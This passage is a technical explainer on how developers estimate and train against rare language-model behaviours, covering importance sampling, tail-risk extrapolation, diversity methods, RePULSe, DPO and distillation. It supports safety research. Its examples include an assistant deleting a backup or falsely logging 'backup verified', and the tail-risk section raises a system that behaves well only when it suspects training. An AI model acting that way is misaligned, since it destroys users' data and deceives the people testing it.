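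Testers without access to a model's weights can change the prompts instead of the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged search that uses the most extreme responses from each stage to choose the next prompts and tracks how unlikely each stage was. The method could estimate the chance of extremely long responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates apply to artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

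With importance sampling, a developer can estimate whether a failure that never appeared in training would happen every day in use. The altered model also supplies examples of the failure. Kim and Barke's experiment, described earlier, used the same kind of correction in training, and many of the runs failed because the updates were too noisy. In measurement, the noise affects only the estimate, and the developer can draw more samples before acting on it. But measuring does not make the policy safer, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes its own method as "diagnostic rather than defensive".

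### Estimating risk without finding an example

These methods still need to produce the failure at least once, in an altered model or under unusual prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested an alternative that extrapolates from the model's internal activity. They estimated how often a random input would make a small model choose a particular next token as its most likely one. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and the estimators could use only about 65,000 inputs. With that many inputs, plain counting nearly always gives zero, whether the true probability is one in 10 billion or far lower.

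Their best extrapolation method splits the model's final internal state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sampled inputs. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,000 inputs, this gives about 4 billion combinations, some of which may produce the target token even if no sampled input did. It beat plain sampling, but importance sampling over inputs generally did better.

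The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a reason to pursue such methods anyway. A system that intends harm might behave well whenever it suspects that it is in training. If it misjudged the situation only once in a trillion attempts, testers would almost certainly not catch it by looking for examples. An estimate based on its internal structure might still reveal that the risk was not zero. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active 1 percent of the time. If they are independent, the probability is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is far too small to measure by sampling. This estimate depends heavily on independence, and it could be much too low for a system that deliberately plans harm, because the planning would activate the features together. The center also reports that its methods had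 not yet outperformed importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could train a model to lower such an estimate directly. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them. With extrapolation, the training signal would come from the estimated probability of a failure nobody had observed, so the policy could learn about behaviour it never sampled. They did not test this kind of training, and if the estimate had errors, the policy could lower it without lowering the real risk.

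## Ways to train on behaviour the policy does not produce

The reward model's score for a rare behaviour has little effect on the policy, both because the policy seldom samples the behaviour and because the policy gradient gives it little weight even when averaged over many samples. Most remedies fix only one of these problems. Some also train the policy on data the reward model never scored, so someone else's judgment replaces the reward model's scores.

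| Method | Reaches behaviour the policy almost never samples | Gives that behaviour full weight | Whose judgment reaches the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More varied sampling from the policy | Slightly more often | No | The reward model's |
| Rollouts from a second model, with importance weights | Yes | No | The reward model's |
| Rollouts from a second model, without those weights | Yes | Yes | The reward model's |
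| Demonstrations | Yes | Yes, for good behaviour | That of whoever chose them |
| Preference pairs | Yes, if they come from elsewhere | Yes | That of whoever ranked them |
| Rollouts from chosen starting points | If it is likely from there | Partly | The reward model's |
| A teacher's next-token probabilities | Only at points the policy visits | Yes, with the right loss | The teacher's |

### Drawing more varied responses from the policy

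The simplest way to vary the rollouts is to raise the sampling temperature. A temperature of 2 replaces each next-token probability with its square root, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the server assistant gives its most likely next token a probability of 99 percent, a thousand other tokens 0.001 percent each, and the token that begins a backup deletion one in 100 million. At a temperature of 2, the deletion token becomes about 2,400 times as likely, or roughly one in 42,000. But the most likely token falls to 24 percent, and the thousand others, most of which make no sense there, take nearly all the rest. After a few dozen tokens the text would be gibberish, so the assistant would hardly ever complete a working command.

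Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, saw this trade-off when they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent random characters. It named more than 10 percent of them Astrid, and changing the temperature didn't restore variety without a sharp loss of quality. A more selective method starts new branches only at tokens where the model is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues, whose token-level update was discussed earlier, tried this on 500 health questions and got fewer acceptable answers than ordinary sampling produced in the same number of attempts.

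Developers can also keep the policy varied by controlling its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the next tokens. Rewarding a response the policy already favours lowers entropy, and penalising it raises entropy. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this to keep entropy within a target range. When entropy falls below the range, their code discards rollouts with positive advantages. When it rises above the range, the code discards those with negative advantages. The target falls gradually because training with a fixed target became unstable in long runs.

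Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on mathematics problems with the paper's method, averaged 15.1 percent accuracy per attempt on 30 AIME problems, compared with 8.9 percent with plain GRPO. It solved 46.7 percent of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 40.0 percent, a difference of two problems. The paper's abstract reports a 50 percent gain in pass@K, the share of problems solved at least once in K attempts, which is much larger than the gain here. The reward model's scores still drive every update, but penalties on common responses mostly move probability to other common responses, so very rare ones gain little.

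A third approach rewards variety directly. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores sets of responses instead of single ones. Another language model groups the responses by strategy. A set's score is its average reward multiplied by the number of different strategies in it, divided by the size of the set. A response's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets.

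Suppose three rollouts clear temporary files and score 1, and a fourth looks for the program that is filling the disk, fails and scores 0. The four rollouts form four sets of three. The set without the failed rollout has an average reward of 1 and one strategy among three responses, so it scores 0.33. Each of the other sets has an average reward of $\frac{2}{3}$ and two strategies among three responses, so it scores $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = 0.44$. The failed rollout therefore gets a small positive advantage of +0.03, whereas the basic GRPO calculation would give it −0.75. This encourages the policy to keep trying a strategy that has not worked yet. But a rollout that deletes the backup and scores 0 would get the same advantage, because it also uses a new strategy.

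On mathematics tests, this method improved pass@k by up to 20 percent. After training with plain GRPO, the same model did worse than its base model at only 32 attempts.

*MoDA*, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), gives the policy numbered roles and rewards each response for differing from the most similar other response to the same prompt. To avoid rewarding responses that are different but bad, it gives this bonus only if the reward model scores the response above a threshold based on the original policy's responses to that prompt. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training. The policy's average accuracy on seven general tests rose by about 10 percentage points.

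These methods help most with moderately rare behaviour. Suppose one of them makes unusual responses ten times as likely. A solution with a probability of one in 1,000 then appears in 15 percent of groups of 16 responses, up from 1.6 percent, which is often enough to learn from. A behaviour with a probability of one in 100 million rises to one in 10 million, and 10,000 rollouts still have only a 0.1 percent chance of containing it. The weighting problem also remains, as Orney and colleagues show for their own method. Reference resets and inverse probability scaling also work only on responses that the policy samples.

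### Telling the policy what its answer lacked

Zhang and colleagues give the policy more feedback than a single score. They score answers against a checklist, show the policy its best failed attempts and the items each one missed, and ask it to revise those attempts. They then add the best revision to the group of rollouts and train the policy on the whole group. In their test on health questions, this guided sampling found more acceptable answers than ordinary sampling with the same number of attempts.

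If the checklist for the full disk includes "find out why the disk filled up", a policy that finds the fault once in a million attempts without that hint might find it once in ten attempts with it. But someone has to put the item on the checklist, and the policy has to be able to carry it out when told to.

Training also computes the revised answer's probability with the hint in the prompt. This directly teaches the policy to find the fault when given the hint, and any effect without the hint depends on the policy using the same weights in both cases. Zhang and colleagues still report better results than ordinary reinforcement learning on instruction following, writing and medical questions.

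### Rollouts from a second model

A developer can also draw rollouts from a different model that often shows the behaviour, such as the altered copies that researchers use to estimate rare failures. *PosteriorBench* (2026) defines the general task as finding transcripts that show a given behaviour and that the original model would plausibly produce.

Suppose the second model is the altered assistant from the previous section, which deletes the backup in half of its rollouts, while the policy does so in one in a million. To keep the average update the same as in ordinary training, the training code applies the same correction as before, multiplying each rollout's update by an importance weight. This weight is the policy's probability for the rollout divided by the second model's, so each deletion gets a weight of 1/500,000.

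In 10,000 rollouts, the second model deletes the backup about 5,000 times, and these deletions have a combined weight of 0.01. The policy would delete the backup 0.01 times on average in 10,000 of its own rollouts, so the expected total is the same. The total is much noisier with the policy's own rollouts, because 99 percent of batches contain no deletion. With the second model's rollouts, it varies by only about 1 percent from batch to batch.

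Importance weights therefore get rare behaviour into the samples but do not increase its weight in the expected gradient. With a penalty of 1, the two-action policy from earlier would still need about 500,000 time units to halve its rate of deletion. A larger penalty would speed this up, and the second model would supply the deletions to penalise. A poorly chosen second model can also add noise, as it did in Kim and Barke's experiment, because it rarely draws responses that the policy favours and those responses then get very large weights. Drawing half of the rollouts from the policy prevents this by capping every weight at 2.

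Angell and colleagues note that this correction requires that both models can produce the same outputs. The correction suits measurement, but a developer who wants to quickly teach the policy to avoid a rare action has to change the training objective.

### Penalising what the second model finds

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePULSe, a method that adds a second term to ordinary reinforcement learning. RePULSe addresses premise 1 by training a second model to find bad responses and then lowering the probability that the policy gives them.

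The second model aims at a distribution that favours responses with low scores:

$$\sigma(y) \propto \pi(y)\, e^{-\lambda r(y)}.$$

This has the same form as the closed-form optimum for the policy, but with the sign of the reward reversed, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight low-scoring responses get. Suppose deleting the backup scores −10 and has a probability of one in a million, and every other response scores 0.6. With $\lambda = 1$, deletions make up about 4 percent of the target distribution, and with $\lambda = 2$ they make up 99.9 percent. The training code uses importance weights to correct the second model's samples towards this target rather than back to the policy's own probabilities.

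This removes both limits. In the two-action example, if half of the samples are deletions and the added term has a weight of 1, the probability of a deletion halves in about 0.7 time units. The reward model affects the policy because its scores determine which responses the method penalises.

RePULSe still has to find the bad responses. Its second model learns from the scores of its own samples, so it needs to sample gradually worse responses before it can reach the worst ones. If none of its samples short of deleting the backup scores lower than usual, its training won't move it toward deleting the backup. Zhao and colleagues tried a version that targeted only responses scoring below a fixed threshold, and it did worse. They suspect this was partly because that version gives no signal when no sample falls below the threshold.

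They illustrated RePULSe with DistilGPT2, a small language model, which had to continue the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens. These outputs were short enough to calculate the total probability of offensive ones exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that probability quickly at first, then barely at all. RePULSe kept lowering it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per update, so it was given half as many updates in the comparison. Two tokens are far simpler than a server session, where the harmful outcome may depend on a long series of commands.

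### Demonstrations

Demonstrations solve both problems for rare good behaviour, because the training text contains the behaviour whether or not the policy would have produced it. Imitation raises the demonstrated action's logit at a rate of $1-p$, where $p$ is its probability, so the push is strongest when the action is rare. In the two-action example, this gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p)^2.$$

This is where the earlier figure of 7 time units comes from, for a good action that starts at a probability of one in a million. An action that starts at one in 100 million takes about 10 units to reach a probability of one half, compared with 50 million under the exact policy gradient.

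Demonstrations are much less effective against rare bad behaviour. Suppose the policy already chooses the safe action 999,999 times in a million, and a developer demonstrates that action. The factor $1-p$ is then one in a million, so each example barely changes the policy. Halving the probability of the harmful action takes about 500,000 time units, the same as under the policy gradient with a penalty of 1. Suppressing a rare action quickly requires training data that include the action and mark it as bad.

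Someone also has to know what to demonstrate. An accurate reward model can give a high score to a repair that fixes the full disk, but it can't write one, and the developer may not know how to either. Ordinary imitation doesn't use the reward model, so if a demonstration is wrong, the policy learns the mistake. To catch such mistakes, a developer can use the reward model to select the demonstrations.

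RRV and colleagues did this to produce the varied solutions they used before reinforcement learning. For each question, they prompted the model to use a particular approach and drew 128 solutions. They kept those with a correct answer and used a reward model to pick the one that best followed the approach. The selected solutions were more varied than those from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, and led to better results after reinforcement learning. But the model had to be able to produce those solutions when prompted.

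A policy may also imitate a behaviour well without using it elsewhere. In Anthropic's experiments, examples of refusing a temptation reduced misbehaviour only modestly, even in tests similar to those examples. Demonstrations also cover a limited set of situations, so an assistant that makes an unusual mistake early in a task may reach a state that no demonstration shows how to handle.

Demonstrations can make other behaviour rarer, too. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) measured how much the characters, places and plots varied in stories written by models. Variety increased with model size among base models but decreased with size among instruction-tuned models. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, adding more examples reduced variety further.

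They largely prevented this loss by adding short notes on topic and content to the pretraining documents and then not training the model to predict such notes during fine-tuning. A model with 2.5 billion parameters lost about 85 percent less variety in its stories this way than it would have with ordinary fine-tuning. A developer would have to plan for this method before pretraining.

### Preference pairs

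Preference pairs let a developer mark a behaviour as bad without waiting for the policy to produce it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ to the same prompt. It measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred one, relative to the base model:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^-)}.$$

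The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\beta m})$, which falls as $m$ grows. If the policy is a table of logits, the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. The update therefore raises the preferred response's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount, however rare either response is. With $\beta = 1$, training on a pair in which keeping the backup is preferred to deleting it halves a one-in-a-million deletion rate in less than one time unit.

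The policy learns the judgment of the person or reward model that ranked the pair. Someone has to supply the transcript of the deletion, but they can write it by hand. If the pairs contain only the policy's own samples, the policy can again learn only about behaviour it samples. Lanchantin and colleagues built such pairs by preferring the most unusual of the good responses and rejecting the most common of the poor ones. This made character descriptions up to 45.6 percent more varied than online DPO did, but the method could choose only among responses the policy had sampled.

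### Likelihood displacement

DPO trains only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so both can become less likely as long as the preferred one's probability falls by a smaller factor. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

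The cause is how a language model computes its logits. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and each token has a list of the same length. A token's logit is the dot product of its list and the hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list, which raises the logit of any token whose list points in that direction.

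Suppose that "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−2, 1), where the first number represents agreement. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its hidden state in the direction (1, −1). A full step in that direction lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, and raises the logit of "Yes" by 1. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but the model is now more likely to agree.

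This can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. The model already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70 percent of them both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. Training lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and that of a smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, from 80.5 to 54.8 percent.

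Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs whose two responses were least alike, judged by the model's hidden states, removed the problem. It also didn't occur with human-labelled answers from a range of other models.

The best pair for training against a rare failure has one clearly good response and one clearly bad one. A policy that seldom fails mostly produces pairs of good responses, so the developer needs bad examples from elsewhere. If the assistant refuses to delete a backup in both of its own samples, preferring one refusal for its wording might make deletion more likely.

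### Starting rollouts at a chosen point

A developer can also let the policy choose its own actions but from a chosen starting point. Suppose one episode in 10,000 reaches a point where the assistant is about to clear the backup folder, and from there it deletes the backup one time in 100. From an ordinary start, the probability of deletion is one in a million. If the developer writes the transcript up to that point and has the policy continue, 10,000 rollouts contain about 100 deletions, and the reward model scores all of them. By the two-action calculation, halving the deletion rate at that point then takes about 50 units of time instead of 500,000.

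Starting rollouts at points the developer chose lets the reward model's judgment reach the policy, but only at those points. The policy reaches the dangerous point more often, but actions it rarely takes there remain rare. If the assistant deletes the backup only once in a million visits to that point, starting there doesn't help. The training teaches the assistant to recover at the dangerous point, but not to avoid getting there, unless some rollouts start earlier. If the policy would never write the transcript it starts from, what it learns may not carry over to its own mistakes. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on a related idea called failure-prefix conditioning.

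Developers often won't know which partial transcripts lead to a disaster. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find them using only the original model. The method pauses responses partway through, uses the model's internal activity to estimate which are most likely to reach the rare event, and draws more of the remaining samples from those.

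Suppose, for simplicity, that deleting the backup requires three steps and that the assistant takes each one 1 time in 100. Of 1,000 episodes, about 10 include the first step. The developer runs 100 continuations from each of those 10 episodes, and about 10 of the 1,000 continuations include the second step. Running 100 more from each of those produces about 10 deletions. This uses 3,000 short runs, whereas ordinary sampling would need a million full episodes to produce one deletion on average.

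Each deletion found this way has 1/10,000 the weight of an ordinary one, because the developer made 100 copies twice. Liu and colleagues used such weights to estimate how often the event occurs, and did not use their method for training. Keeping the weights in training would make the gradient tiny again, as it does for a second model. Without them, the developer would train the policy from the partial transcripts that the search found.

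### A teacher that scores every next token

Unlike the reward model, a teacher model can give a probability for every possible next token at every point in the response, including tokens the policy did not choose. In on-policy distillation, the policy writes a response and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each point. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on this method by Agarwal and colleagues.

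Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of one in a million and the teacher gives it 30 percent. This token might begin the command that finds the program filling the disk. If the training loss is the KL divergence of the policy from the teacher, averaged over the teacher's probabilities, the push on each logit is the teacher's probability minus the policy's, which is about 0.3 for this token. The policy therefore learns about the token the first time it reaches that point, without having to sample it.

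The direction of the divergence matters because, if the loss instead averages over the policy's probabilities, the formula for the push includes the policy's own probability as a factor. The push then falls to about 0.00001, so the weighting problem returns.

A teacher can also lead the policy to behaviour it has not sampled. Once the policy takes the first step of a repair more often, more of its rollouts reach the second step, where the teacher's probabilities train it on what to do next. A three-step repair that the policy would complete once in a million attempts can therefore become common without the policy first completing it by chance. However, the policy learns the teacher's preferences, including its mistakes. An accurate reward model affects the result only if the developer used it to train the teacher or adds its scores to the policy's training.

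The teacher does not directly train the policy on situations the policy never reaches. If no rollout contains a failed backup and a maintenance log that needs an entry, the low probability the teacher gives to writing "backup verified" has no direct effect on the policy.
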